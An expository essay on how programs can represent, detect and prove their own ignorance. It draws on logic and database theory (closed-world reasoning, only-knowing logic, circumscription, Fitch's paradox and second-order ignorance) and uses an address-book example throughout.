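# Can a program know what information it lacks?

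## What it means for a program to know that its information is incomplete

Computer programs answer questions using information that people supply or that the programs collect, and this information is almost never complete. Logicians, database designers, roboticists and machine-learning researchers have all asked whether a program can detect that something is missing, represent that fact, and report it or act on it. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", illustrated the problem with a telephone number.

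McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, imagined a robot that has to observe whether it knows a certain person's number. The robot keeps everything it knows as sentences in a logical language. If the number is in memory, or the robot can get it by some procedure, finding this out is likely to be simple deduction, and the search stops at the first success. If the number is not there, the robot has to reach a conclusion about all of its sentences taken together: none of them contains the number, and no chain of reasoning from them would produce it. One failed lookup does not establish that. The number might follow from two sentences stored far apart, one placing Mike in Pat's office and another giving the number of that office. (The negative conclusion also runs into Gödel's theorem, because it implies that the robot's sentences are consistent.)

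A robot that cannot conclude that it doesn't know something will keep searching or will guess. McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, expected robots to need this conclusion often, since it is the reason to stop consulting memory and look outside. *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, by Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, describes a small example from a 2004 workshop held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Someone asks whether any team used radar to identify landmarks in the agency's vehicle challenge. A self-aware system would first conclude that it does not know. Only then would it reason that it needs to find someone who does, and that Sebastian Thrun may know or may know someone who knows.

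### Gaps in an address book

Suppose a program's whole knowledge base is this address book. A knowledge base is a store of statements and a procedure that answers questions from them.

| Name | Telephone number |
|---|---|
| Ada | 555-0142 |
| Ben | has a telephone, number not known |
| Cora | same as Ada's |
| Dev | the number on his card |

Eve works down the corridor and has a telephone, but no line of the book mentions her.

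Ben's number is a *known gap*, an item of information that the program lacks and represents as lacking. Eve's number is an *unknown gap*, an item that the program lacks but does not represent as lacking. The book also has no column for e-mail addresses, and the program has no term for them, so it cannot mark Ada's e-mail address as missing. This kind of unknown gap, in which the program has no vocabulary or concept for the missing item, is called *unawareness*. A new line in the book would be enough to represent Eve's number, and the program might well add one itself, but representing e-mail addresses requires extending the language in which the program keeps its records.

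Cora's line contains no digits, but there is no gap because the program can work out her number. Dev's line has something in it, but Dev's number is still missing. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, considers a robot whose memory holds the statement that Bill's number is "the easiest phone number". Even if the statement is true, the robot does not know Bill's number unless it also knows which digits that means. Similarly, a program that only checks whether a cell is filled will count Dev's number as known. If it checks for digits instead, the unknown gap becomes a known one, although the program has learned nothing new about Dev.

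Everyday machines also have undetected gaps in their information. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes the heating in his own house, where a controller was supposed to shut off the hot water but failed because a valve had stuck. Nothing in the system registered the failure, so it could neither report it nor allow for it. This was arguably unawareness as well, if the controls could not represent a valve's condition. McCarthy adds that a simple thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo. That doesn't need fixing, and the same is true of most of the information any program lacks. Missing information is worth calling a gap only if it bears on a question the program should be able to handle.

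A program can also know that it is liable to have unknown gaps. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, gives the case of a machine that knows, perhaps because a sensor is broken, that it will not necessarily notice a low battery. Leaving out an index for the current situation, he writes this as

Knows(Machine, ¬∀s (LowBattery(s) → Aware(LowBattery(s)))).

The equivalent in the address book would be a note on the cover that reads "some colleagues are missing". That note gives the program reason to be cautious about every name it fails to find. Eve's number is still an unknown gap, because the note does not mention her.

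### What a failed search means

If a program is asked whether Eve has a telephone, and nothing in the book implies that she does, what it should answer depends on the rule for reading the book. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything that the stored information does not contain or imply is false, so the program answers no, which is wrong. Under the *open-world assumption*, anything that the stored information does not contain or imply may be true or false, so the program cannot tell whether Eve has a telephone.

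Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) sets out both rules formally and explains why designers so often choose the closed one. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. His other example has four teachers, three students and a table of four facts about who teaches whom. Two of the teachers have no entry for student B, but the open-world answer to "Who does not teach B?" is the empty set, because the table doesn't state that they don't teach B. Getting the expected answer under the open rule would require adding the negative facts, and there are eight of them, twice the number of positive ones. In a database of realistic size, the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones. The closed rule lets the program infer them instead, but it assumes, in Reiter's words, that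 "there are no gaps in our knowledge."

The closed rule turns gaps into false statements, and the false "no" about Eve looks exactly like a correct "no". Some known gaps can also make the store contradict itself. If the book records that Ben's number is either 555-0150 or 555-0151, the program can prove neither, so the rule adds the denial of each, which contradicts the recorded statement. Reiter gives this case in abstract form and proves that it cannot arise in a consistent Horn database, where no statement offers more than one positive alternative. But a Horn database therefore cannot contain the either-or statements in which a store would record partial ignorance.

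The open rule allows for gaps in a program's information. In Reiter's example, four people are each in one of two cities, and the system has a record of where only two of them are. Asked where everyone is, the system names the city for those two and answers "one or the other" for the rest. But the open rule doesn't identify the gaps. Under this rule, a program that fails to prove that Eve has a telephone draws no conclusion. To conclude that it lacks this information, it must also reason about what it has stored, which is the hard half of the telephone-number problem.

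Imielinski (1999), in a review also titled *On Closed World Data Bases*, calls the two readings equally reasonable. That seems right for databases in general, but which reading suits a particular table depends on how somebody filled it in, and the rows do not record that. Schubert's example of a robot shows what recording it would involve. The robot tells its owner that there were no telephone calls while the owner was away. It could say so just because it finds no call in memory, but Schubert considers this policy "extremely hazardous", as the robot may have been out of earshot. A better robot reasons from stated premises: it hears the telephone whenever it is conscious and within earshot, it remembers such events for several days, and its log shows that it was conscious and within earshot the whole time. If the conclusion turns out wrong, the owner can see which premise was false. Similarly,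 a note in the address book saying that it lists every member of the chess club would justify answering "no", but only to questions about the club's members. Such a note is a *completeness statement*, a recorded assertion that some named part of a store has nothing missing.

### Representing a gap, detecting it, acting on it

The entry for Ben shows that a program can hold a mark for a missing item without having discovered that the item was missing, since somebody typed the mark in. Representing a gap means having a way to record "Ben's number is missing" in the store. Detecting it means finding this out by examining the store or the question. The program may then report the gap, ask someone, look elsewhere, or abstain (decline to give a definite answer).

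A program can have one of these three abilities without the others, so evidence of one is only weak evidence of the rest. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything reports gaps without detecting any. An operating system can detect that it is short of memory and respond without general reasoning. Amir and colleagues class this as self-monitoring and distinguish it from explicit self-awareness, in which a system's knowledge about itself is available to its general reasoning. They also describe an early version of KRAKEN, a program that built up a large knowledge base by questioning its users. It asked for information, as a program aware of its gaps would, but it had no representation of why it was asking, so it could not judge whether a question was worth asking. Language models fail in the opposite way when they answer although they should have abstained.

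A program need not act on every gap it knows about, and one that tried to would be of little use. McCarthy's *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of experienced air travellers, who rarely ask in advance how to get from one flight to the next at an airport. They do not know the way, but they are confident that the information will be there when they need it.

What a sensible program does next depends a good deal on where the information is missing:

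- **In the program's store.** Eve's number is in the telephone company's records, and the program can go and get it.
- **In the question.** If the book lists two people called Sam, a request for "Sam's number" leaves out a surname. The store may be perfectly complete, and the program should turn back to the person asking.
- **In the world's record.** Nobody wrote down who rang Ada's office on some afternoon decades ago. More searching will not help, and the right answer is that nobody knows.

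All of these lead to an *unanswerable question*, one that the available information does not settle. A test built from only one of them gives little evidence about how a program handles the others. A program might be good at spotting a missing surname but bad at recognising that its own records are sparse.

Needing time to work out an answer is different from lacking information. Schubert's imagined robot, asked whether 76543 is prime, says that it does not immediately know, thinks, and then says yes. It had all the information it needed from the start but had not yet done the calculation.

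### The sense in which a program "knows"

McCarthy argues that ascribing beliefs or knowledge to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people predict, understand or repair the machine. He ascribes three possible beliefs about the room to a thermostat: that it is too cold, too hot or OK. He admits that this example is partly a provocation, because anyone can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. The ascribed beliefs should come from observation, be coherent, and explain what the machine does in pursuit of its goals. He also prefers the simplest ascription, so he ascribes no beliefs to a stone.

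The thermostat has no beliefs about its own beliefs. Machines with such beliefs were rare when McCarthy wrote, and he thought that programs would need them to "reason about what knowledge they lack and where to get it". If we apply his test to missing information, a program knows, in a functional sense, that it lacks an item if it is in a state that depends on the item being missing, and if that state can guide the program as the same knowledge would guide a person, towards asking, searching or holding back. The program doesn't have to succeed in acting. McCarthy would still say that a thermostat knows the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so helps with the repair.

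The philosopher John Searle thought this was only a manner of speaking. *Minds, Brains and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues that running a program is never sufficient by itself for intentionality, the property by which a thought is about something. Searle found the thermostat example comic. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy seriously listing the three. If Searle is right, the address-book program does not literally know that Ben's number is missing. It contains a mark that people read as being about Ben.

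Few findings about missing information depend on whether Searle or McCarthy is right. The two could agree on whether a statement follows from a store, whether a database returned a false "no", how often a language model abstains, and whether some internal quantity predicts its errors. Their dispute does affect whether we should say that a program understands its own ignorance, or that its "I don't know" expresses a thought. The functional sense of "know" leaves both questions open. McCarthy saw no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept of "too cold"; he wrote that the structure of that sentence belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

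### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A logical proof can establish what a program of a given design can conclude about its stored information, however fast it runs, and what it can express about items it has no vocabulary for. Whether a working program fits that design is a separate question. Statistical methods can estimate how much of a source a program has not seen, but not what the unseen items are. Databases and robots built to record their own gaps show how much work it takes to keep those records accurate. The history of systems in use reveals gaps that no designer thought to record.

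Language models do not store their information as a list of statements that someone could check, so the evidence about them is less direct. Behavioural tests measure how often a model abstains when it should. On their own, these tests cannot show whether a model that answered had missed the gap or had detected it and answered anyway, so researchers also look for signs of the gap in the model's internal activity. Training experiments examine whether a model can learn to abstain on the right questions or just becomes more reluctant to answer.

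## What a reasoning program can prove about its own ignorance

A robot that doesn't find a telephone number in its memory can't yet conclude that it doesn't know the number, because other facts in memory may imply it. Since the early 1980s, logicians have studied this problem in programs that store what they know as sentences and answer questions by deduction. Such a program doesn't know an answer if its stored sentences don't imply one, and logicians have proved results about when a program can reach that conclusion and when it can't.

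### Asking a store about itself

Suppose somebody tells a program only that Ann or Bob teaches a certain course. The program stores this in first-order logic, a formal language for describing things, their properties and their relations, using terms such as "or", "not", "all" and "some". If a user asks whether anyone teaches the course, the program answers yes. If the user asks whether Ann teaches it, or whether Bob does, the program cannot answer yes or no. But the user cannot ask whether the program knows who the teacher is, because the sentences of the language describe only the course and the people, not the program.

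The computer scientist Hector Levesque argued from 1981 onwards that an incomplete knowledge base needs a language that can describe its own state as well as the world. His *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) defines a knowledge base by what people can ask it and tell it, and leaves its internal data structures open. The TELL operation takes a knowledge base and a sentence and produces a new knowledge base that includes the sentence. ASK takes the same inputs and returns whether the knowledge base knows the sentence. *Using Dempster-Shafer Theory in Knowledge Representation* (2013), which adapts the scheme to degrees of belief, lists a third operation, EMPTY, which creates a knowledge base that nobody has told anything yet.

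ASK and TELL both accept sentences containing the *knowledge operator* K. Kp means that the program knows p, that is, that p follows from what people have told it. Two such sentences are true of the program in the example:

K ∃x Teaches(x)

¬∃x K Teaches(x)

If K comes before "there is an x", the sentence means that the program knows somebody teaches the course. If K comes after "there is an x" and "not" comes before the whole sentence, it means that there is nobody the program knows to be teaching the course. A user who could only ask about one person at a time would have to ask about everyone to find this out.

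The standard way to check sentences with K is to consider every way the world could be, given what the program has heard. If only Ann and Bob are candidates, three possibilities remain:

| Possible world | Ann teaches | Bob teaches | Somebody teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The program knows whatever is true in every row. It knows that somebody teaches, but not that Ann does, which is false in row 2, or that Bob does, which is false in row 1. A program can know quite a lot about a person it can't identify. Schwering (2017), in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, uses the sentence "I don't know who Sally's father is, but I know he's rich". A store that implies this might contain the statements that Sally's father is Frank or Fred and that, whoever he is, he is rich.

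Levesque's main technical result was that a store can keep the sentences people tell it that contain K as ordinary first-order sentences. The method replaces each expression containing K with a plain description of the individuals it applies to. In the example, "K Teaches(x)" applies to nobody, so the question "Does somebody teach the course whom you do not know to teach it?" reduces to "Does somebody teach the course?", and the answer is yes. If someone then tells the program that Ann teaches the course, "K Teaches(x)" reduces to "x = Ann". The question becomes whether somebody other than Ann teaches the course, which the stored sentences don't settle.

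TELL works in the same way. Someone might tell the program that it knows of every teacher of the course:

∀x (Teaches(x) → K Teaches(x))

A program can be given the completeness statement "I already know everyone who teaches the course". If its store contains the fact that Ann teaches the course, the statement reduces to "anyone who teaches the course is Ann", and the program can then answer no when asked whether Bob teaches it. If the store contains only the fact that Ann or Bob teaches the course, the statement reduces to "nobody teaches the course", which contradicts that fact. The contradiction is useful because it exposes a false claim of completeness.

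### What "I know p" leaves open

The program knows that Ann or Bob teaches the course. It would know this equally well if someone had told it outright that Ann does, since "Ann or Bob" follows from "Ann". So from

K (Teaches(Ann) ∨ Teaches(Bob))

nobody can derive ¬K Teaches(Ann). Halpern and Lakemeyer (2001), in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, therefore read the operator as "the agent knows at least p". A list of the things a program knows, however long, implies nothing about what it doesn't know unless there is some guarantee that the list is finished.

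*Circumscriptive Ignorance* (Konolige, 1982) describes a type of inference that starts from the premise that an agent has only limited information, resources or strategies to work with. Konolige applied it to the Wise Man Puzzle. In a version with two men, a king announces that at least one of them has a white spot on his forehead, and each man can see only the other's spot. Both spots are in fact white. To predict what the first man will say, a program has to prove that he does not know the colour of his own spot. It can prove this only if it may assume that he has nothing to go on except the king's announcement and the other man's forehead. If he might also have a mirror, the proof fails. Konolige treated this as one of many ways to infer ignorance, and cited research by Collins showing that people also reason from the limits of their own memory and means of gathering information.

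Levesque (1987), in *All I Know*, built the guarantee into the logic itself, and a longer paper, *All I know* (1990), gave the full account. The new operator is O, for "only knowing", and Op means that p is all the program knows. In terms of possible worlds:

- **Kp** requires p to be true in every world that the program considers possible.
- **Op** requires this too, and also requires the program to consider possible every world in which p is true.

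If "Ann or Bob teaches the course" is all the program knows, the table must contain all three rows. Ann does not teach in row 2, so ¬K Teaches(Ann) follows. In general, as Schwering explains, everything that does not follow from p is unknown under Op, because its negation is consistent with p. Op therefore determines both what the program knows and what it does not know.

Most of these logics also contain *negative introspection*, the principle that whoever does not know p knows that they do not know p:

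¬Kp → K¬Kp

In the possible-worlds picture, this principle holds automatically. Whether Kp is true depends on the whole set of worlds, not on any one of them, so if Kp is false, it is false at every world in the set, and the program knows that it does not know p. A program that satisfied the principle would know about every gap in its knowledge that its language can express. Halpern and Lakemeyer call the principle appropriate for sufficiently introspective agents. It describes an ideal but gives no method for a program to find out that it does not know p.

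Robert Moore's *autoepistemic logic*, from 1983, describes an ideally rational agent who reflects on their own beliefs. If the agent believes p, they believe that they believe it, and if they do not believe p, they believe that they do not. Moore's best-known example is how people know that they have no older brother. Few have ever been told so, but they believe they would know about an older brother if they had one, notice that they know of none, and conclude that they have none. Their ignorance is evidence about the world only because they assume they would know of any older brother, which is again a claim of completeness.

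An agent's premises do not always determine what the agent is ignorant of. Suppose an agent has only two premises, "if I do not believe P, then Q is true" and "if I do not believe Q, then P is true". The agent can coherently believe Q without believing P, or P without believing Q, and the premises give no reason to prefer either. This cannot happen with Levesque's O when the agent's premises are all plain facts about the world.

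### Two separate limits

O defines what a program does not know, but the program may not be able to work this out. A general obstacle in first-order logic is that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is valid (true under all interpretations). Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this in 1936, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes.

A machine can list everything that follows from a store by generating all possible proofs in order of length, so every consequence eventually appears. No machine can list everything that doesn't follow. If one could, anyone could determine whether a sentence follows by running both machines until it appeared on one of the lists, and Church and Turing ruled out an algorithm of that kind. A program searching for a proof may find one after a minute or a year, but if no proof exists, it may search forever without any sign that it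 should stop. This can happen even in a fairly simple language. According to Schwering, one existential quantifier, two functions of one argument and equality can be enough.

Levesque's logic has the same problem, because one of its axioms allows conclusions about ignorance only when a certain sentence is consistent. A program can check consistency in propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, but no algorithm can do so in first-order logic. As a result, no program can list all the first-order axioms. Halpern and Lakemeyer add that the first-order proof system later turned out to be incomplete, since some valid sentences have no proof in it.

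A different limit comes from the work of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, and it concerns theories that reason about their own proofs. A theory with enough arithmetic can encode sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a statement such as "this theory proves p" becomes a statement about numbers. Write it Prov(p). Löb's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states it for Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), is that the theory proves Prov(p) → p only in the trivial case where it already proves p. It follows that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove of any sentence that it does not prove it:

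1. Suppose the theory proves ¬Prov(p) for some sentence p.
2. Everything follows from a contradiction, and the theory has enough arithmetic to prove this about itself. So it proves Prov(0 = 1) → Prov(p).
3. From these two it derives ¬Prov(0 = 1), which expresses its own consistency.
4. If Prov(0 = 1) is false, then Prov(0 = 1) → (0 = 1) is true, so the theory proves that as well.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves 0 = 1. It is inconsistent.

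Arbital's *Löb's theorem* uses steps 4 and 5 to derive Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. The sentence p can be anything, so even if the theory contains nothing about Ann, it can't prove that it doesn't prove "Ann teaches the course". But whenever such a theory does prove p, it can also prove that it proves p.

These results differ in scope and have different remedies. Undecidability means that no single method, whoever applies it, can settle every question in a language, though many particular questions can still be settled. The Gödel–Löb result applies to every sentence p, but it only stops a theory from proving that p does not follow from that same theory. Someone outside the theory who assumes it is consistent may be able to prove this quite easily. The result also depends on how much arithmetic the theory contains.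 Dan Willard has described theories of arithmetic, much weaker than Peano's, that prove their own consistency. Levesque's ASK runs on the store from outside, so it can return ¬Kp after checking that p does not follow, even if the store contains no arithmetic and no proof about itself.

### Smaller languages and searches that end

The simplest way to avoid undecidability is to use a language in which a program can answer every question. In the two-person example, Ann and Bob each either teach or don't, which gives four combinations. The program rules out the one in which neither teaches and checks the other three. This method works for any finite store in propositional logic, although the number of combinations doubles with each new statement.

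Riccardo Rosati proved that a decidable fragment of first-order logic stays decidable when someone adds reasoning about only knowing, as long as the language does not allow "quantifying-in". Quantifying-in means placing a quantifier outside K and its variable inside, as in "there is somebody of whom the program knows that they teach the course". If the store has a finite list of candidates, this restriction matters little, because the program can check whether it knows this of Ann, then of Bob, and so on down the list. It can't do that with an unlimited supply of individuals. Rosati also showed that the propositional case lies at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose problems computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP-complete ones. So even in the propositional case, a program can need an impractical amount of time to establish that it does not know something.

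In logic programming, a program consists of logical rules and uses *negation as failure*. The program tries to prove p, and if the search ends without a proof, it concludes "not p". Under the closed-world assumption, this means that p is false. A more careful designer can read "not p" as "the program has no proof of p" and use a separate sign, −p, for "p is definitely false". The program can then express ignorance about p by concluding both "not p" and "not −p".

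That pair fails when a rule says "Ann or Bob". A logic program with such a rule has two *answer sets*, or alternative collections of conclusions, one in which Ann teaches and one in which Bob does. The program evaluates the test inside each set separately. In Bob's set, there is no proof that Ann teaches and none that she doesn't, so the test reports ignorance about Ann. In Ann's set, it finds that she teaches. The program therefore never concludes outright that it does not know. *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) traces the remedy to papers by Michael Gelfond from 1991 onwards, which added operators that check all the answer sets at once. With these, a rule can fire because the program does not know whether Ann teaches, and designers can write constraints on what the knowledge base contains rather than on the world.

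### Proving ignorance by reinterpretation

A program that keeps full first-order logic can still prove many particular cases of its own ignorance. The idea comes from McCarthy's *circumscription*, a method for concluding that no more things have a property than the axioms require. Suppose a program's axioms are that a creature b is winged and that all flyers are winged. Both axioms stay true if "winged" is redefined as "is a flyer or is b". Under this definition, a creature that is neither a flyer nor b is not winged. The axioms therefore cannot imply that such a creature is winged in the original sense, because the same proof would also work for the new definition and would derive a false statement from true ones.

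This *relative consistency* argument shows that if the axioms are consistent, they are also consistent with the creature having no wings. The program assumes its own consistency instead of trying to prove it, so Gödel's theorem is no obstacle.

Circumscription then goes further and concludes that nothing else is winged. Donald Perlis, in *Autocircumscription* (1988), objected that this takes two steps at once. Finding a possible reading shows that the program does not know the creature to be winged. Declaring that the creature has no wings is a guess on top of that, which one may or may not want to make. Perlis's schema stops before the guess:

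A[Z] ∧ ¬W[Z, y] → ¬K W[P, y]

A[P] stands for all the program's axioms, which use the property P. A[Z] stands for the same axioms with another property Z in place of P. W is the statement whose status the program is testing. If the axioms hold for Z and W fails for Z, the program does not know W.

For the course, let P mean "teaches the course", a be Ann and b be Bob. The axioms are Pa ∨ Pb and a ≠ b, and the statement to test is Py, "y teaches the course".

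1. Let Z(x) be "x = b". This amounts to supposing that Bob, and only Bob, teaches the course.
2. The axioms become (a = b ∨ b = b) ∧ a ≠ b. The program can prove this, since b = b is a truth of logic and a ≠ b is an axiom.
3. The schema gives ¬K(Py) for every y other than b. Ann is not Bob, so ¬K(Pa).
4. Now let Z(x) be "x = a". By the same reasoning, ¬K(Py) for every y other than a, so ¬K(Pb).
5. Nobody is both Ann and Bob, so everyone falls under step 3 or step 4. For every y, ¬K(Py).

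The program has now derived the last line, which means that there is no particular person it knows to teach the course. The schema does not let the program prove that it lacks knowledge it has, such as that a or b teaches the course. To derive ¬K(Pa ∨ Pb), the program would need a Z that makes the axioms true and "Za or Zb" false, but "Za or Zb" is one of the axioms.

The proof needs the axiom a ≠ b. Without it, the program cannot rule out that "Ann" and "Bob" are two names for one person, and at step 3 it gets only "if Ann is not Bob, then I do not know that Ann teaches". Pa still does not follow from Pa ∨ Pb, but the program has no reading with which to prove this. With this method, the program must find and verify a suitable Z for every report of ignorance, and if it fails to find one, it learns nothing.

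Perlis proved that the program's reports of ignorance are correct if the original axioms are consistent and do not mention K. Adding the schema then preserves consistency, and whenever the enlarged theory proves ¬Kp, p does not follow from the original axioms. But the program can contradict itself if it treats "I do not know that y teaches" as a reason to conclude "y does not teach". It would then deny that Ann teaches and that Bob teaches, despite its axiom that at least one of them does. Reiter found this contradiction in closed-world reasoning about either-or statements. McCarthy's circumscription avoids it by requiring that Z apply only to things that P applies to. Perlis could omit this condition because the schema only tests for ignorance.

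McCarthy had asked Perlis how an agent could decide that everything it knows leaves open whether Ronald Reagan is standing or sitting. Perlis gives the agent a few axioms: Bill is seated, Sue is not, everyone is either standing or seated but not both, and Reagan is neither Bill nor Sue. If "seated" is interpreted as "is Bill", the axioms all hold and Reagan is standing, so the agent does not know that he is seated. The axioms also hold if everyone but Sue is seated, so the agent does not know that he is standing. The agent can also use such a conclusion in further reasoning. If it finds that it doesn't know some point about the programming language LISP, and it believes that Bill knows nothing about LISP that it doesn't, it can conclude that Bill doesn't know that point either. Perlis thought this method would perhaps work for most cases of interest to commonsense reasoning, but that hope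 rests on a few small examples in which a person chose the interpretations.

### Why full introspection fails

The schema produces reports about the original axioms, not about the larger theory formed by adding it. Perlis states that no consistent theory whose language allows self-reference can prove Kp whenever it proves p and ¬Kp whenever it does not prove p, where K refers to the theory itself.

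A theory that can refer to its own sentences cannot consistently have both positive and negative introspection. Self-reference makes it possible to construct a sentence D, similar to the liar sentence, that is equivalent to "I do not know D", or ¬KD. If the theory proves D, then by positive introspection it also proves KD, which contradicts D. If it does not prove D, then by negative introspection it proves ¬KD, which is equivalent to D, so it proves D after all, contradicting the assumption.

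Levesque's logic has full introspection and is consistent because its K attaches to a sentence, as "not" does. The language has no names for its own sentences, so D cannot be built in it. Perlis's K applies to names of sentences, which lets a program make general statements about its own knowledge, such as the one about Bill and LISP, but requires introspection to stay partial. A designer therefore has to restrict either introspection or what the program can say about sentences.

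### Credit for every consequence

All the definitions so far count a program as knowing whatever follows from what people have told it, however long the deduction. Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* (1985) opens with two artificial agents about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and it does. The first then points out that the second must also know whether White can force a win, because chess is a finite game and the rules determine the answer. The second agrees, and they decide there is no reason to play.

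Neither agent could search the game tree, and Konolige wrote that even the fastest foreseeable computers could not. The agents' logic is valid if "know" means "has information that implies the answer", but they mistakenly applied their conclusion to answers they could produce. This failure of self-monitoring is unusual because the agents were not missing any information; they overlooked a limit on their own reasoning. Konolige proposed modeling an agent as a set of beliefs plus a deduction process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of those beliefs' consequences.

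Schwering developed a working system of this kind, building on earlier logics by Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque. It sorts beliefs into levels by how much reasoning they take. At level 0 the system uses its stored statements with only the most direct simplifications. Each further level allows one more *case split*, in which the system picks an unknown quantity and works through its possible values. In the example of Sally's father, the stored statements are that he is Frank or Fred and that he is rich. At level 0 the system does not believe "Frank is rich or Fred is rich", although this follows from them. At level 1 it considers three cases, in which the father is Frank, Fred or someone else. The first two each make the statement true and the third contradicts the store, so the system now believes the statement.

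Reasoning at a fixed level is decidable, so the system always finishes, but its "I do not know" is weaker. At level 0 it correctly reports that it lacks a level-0 belief about Frank and Fred, even though no information is missing. To show that a statement does not follow from the store, the system uses another operator, M, for what it considers possible. M fixes the values of some unknown quantities to show that the store is consistent with the statement being false. This resembles Perlis's search for a reading, but with a bound on the effort. In tests on Sudoku and Minesweeper, low levels were often enough for good results, but both puzzles have strict rules and a fixed set of cells, so it is hard to say how far this carries over to a large store of mixed facts. The second edition of *The Logic of Knowledge Bases* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2022) adds material on tractable reasoning of this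 sort.

A program can also limit its reports to what it has concluded so far. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* treats the time that passes during reasoning as part of the problem and gives "now" a special role in the logic. It includes a program that solves Moore's brother problem in real time. The program can easily check its finite list of conclusions so far, and it need not wait for a search that might never end. If it later deduces that it has a brother, it has to withdraw the conclusion that it has none.

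### Correct about the store

These proofs show that a program whose knowledge consists of formal sentences can represent that it does not know p, and in many cases can derive this with certainty. It can be certain only about whether p follows from its store, not about whether the store is true. Suppose the program was told that Ann or Bob teaches the course, but the teacher is actually Cy. Every derivation above is still valid. The program correctly concludes that it does not know Ann to be the teacher, and it continues to believe that the teacher is Ann or Bob. The possible-worlds definitions allow for this. Halpern and Lakemeyer do not require the real world to be among those the agent considers possible, and they note that their logic is more usually taken as a logic of belief than of knowledge.

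Only knowing, which lets a program state "this is all I know", does not help with this either. That statement describes the limits of the program's knowledge base, and it can be true even when the knowledge base is nearly empty. Somebody still has to supply the claim that the knowledge base covers everything there is to know about the course and its teachers. A program also cannot report ignorance about items its language has no words for, because every such report needs a sentence to follow "I do not know that".

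## What theory says about gaps a program cannot name

A program that has no word for a missing item may still be able to record that something or other is missing, as the note "some colleagues are missing" does on the cover of the address book. Two sentences that sound alike need separating here:

K ∃p (p ∧ ¬Kp)

K (p ∧ ¬Kp)

The first sentence means "I know that there is some truth I do not know", and it is often true. A program that has heard only that Ann or Bob teaches a course knows that at least one of "Ann teaches it" and "Bob teaches it" is true, and that it knows neither. It therefore knows that it lacks a truth, but not which one. The second sentence means "I know that p is true and that I do not know it", for one particular p, and it can never be true of any program.

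### Why nobody can know "p, and I do not know it"

The logician Frederic Fitch published the proof in 1963. He learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the core of the proof needs two principles about knowledge: anyone who knows "p and q" knows p and knows q, and anything known is true.

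1. Suppose K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
2. By the principle about "and", Kp and K¬Kp.
3. Since what one knows is true, K¬Kp gives ¬Kp.
4. Kp and ¬Kp contradict each other, so the supposition is false.

Suppose Eve's number is 555-0160 and the program does not know this. The program can't know "Eve's number is 555-0160 and I do not know that it is", because knowing the first half would make the second half false. Somebody else can know this about the program, and the program can know today that it was true of itself yesterday. The proof does not rule out known gaps. The program knows that it does not know whether Ben's number is 555-0150, and knowing this does not require knowing Ben's number.

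The proof's conclusion is hard to avoid. Robert Nozick denied that knowing "p and q" always means knowing each part, but Timothy Williamson and Mark Jago have given versions of the proof that don't use this principle. Step 3 applies the other principle only to a statement about the program's own ignorance, so the proof also holds for a program with false information about the world, as long as it is right about what it does not know. Most of the debate is about the larger claim that the proof refutes the view that every truth is knowable. *Unknowable Truths* (Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri, 2024) gives reasons to think the arguments against that view are not decisive.

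### Not knowing that one does not know

The philosopher Kit Fine used Fitch's reasoning to study ignorance about one's own ignorance. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, calls someone "ignorant whether p" if they know neither p nor its negation, and writes this as Ip. Someone has *second-order ignorance* if they are ignorant whether they are ignorant whether p, or IIp. Fine argues that nobody can know that they are in this second condition. The argument assumes a standard logic of knowledge called S4:

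- What one knows is true.
- Whoever knows p knows that they know p (positive introspection).
- One knows all logical truths and all the logical consequences of what one knows.

Fine does not assume negative introspection, which would make second-order ignorance impossible from the start. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Second-order ignorance implies ordinary ignorance. Anyone who knew p would know that they knew it, and so would know that they were not ignorant whether p. The same holds for anyone who knew that p was false.
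2. Let q be "I am ignorant whether p". By step 1, q is true of anyone with second-order ignorance. They also do not know q, since they can't tell whether they are ignorant. So q ∧ ¬Kq holds.
3. If they knew of their second-order ignorance, they would know this consequence of it, which gives K(q ∧ ¬Kq).
4. Fitch's proof rules that out.

It follows that second-order ignorance implies ignorance of every higher order. For any p, one either is not ignorant whether p, is ignorant and knows it, or is ignorant at every level.

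A program that searches for a proof of p, finds none, and never establishes that none exists would be in the last of these conditions. It could not even correctly conclude that it will never find out whether it knows p. If it knew p, it would know that it did, so a program certain of never finding out could infer that it does not know p, and would thereby have found out.

Fine points out that, as a result, people cannot always find what they don't know by listing everything they know, checking that the list is complete, and seeing what is missing. If someone has second-order ignorance whether p, neither p nor its negation is on the list, but they cannot know that both are missing. Nor can anyone know that they have second-order ignorance about at least one statement in a given finite set, such as a set with one statement for each candidate who might win a seat in the senate.

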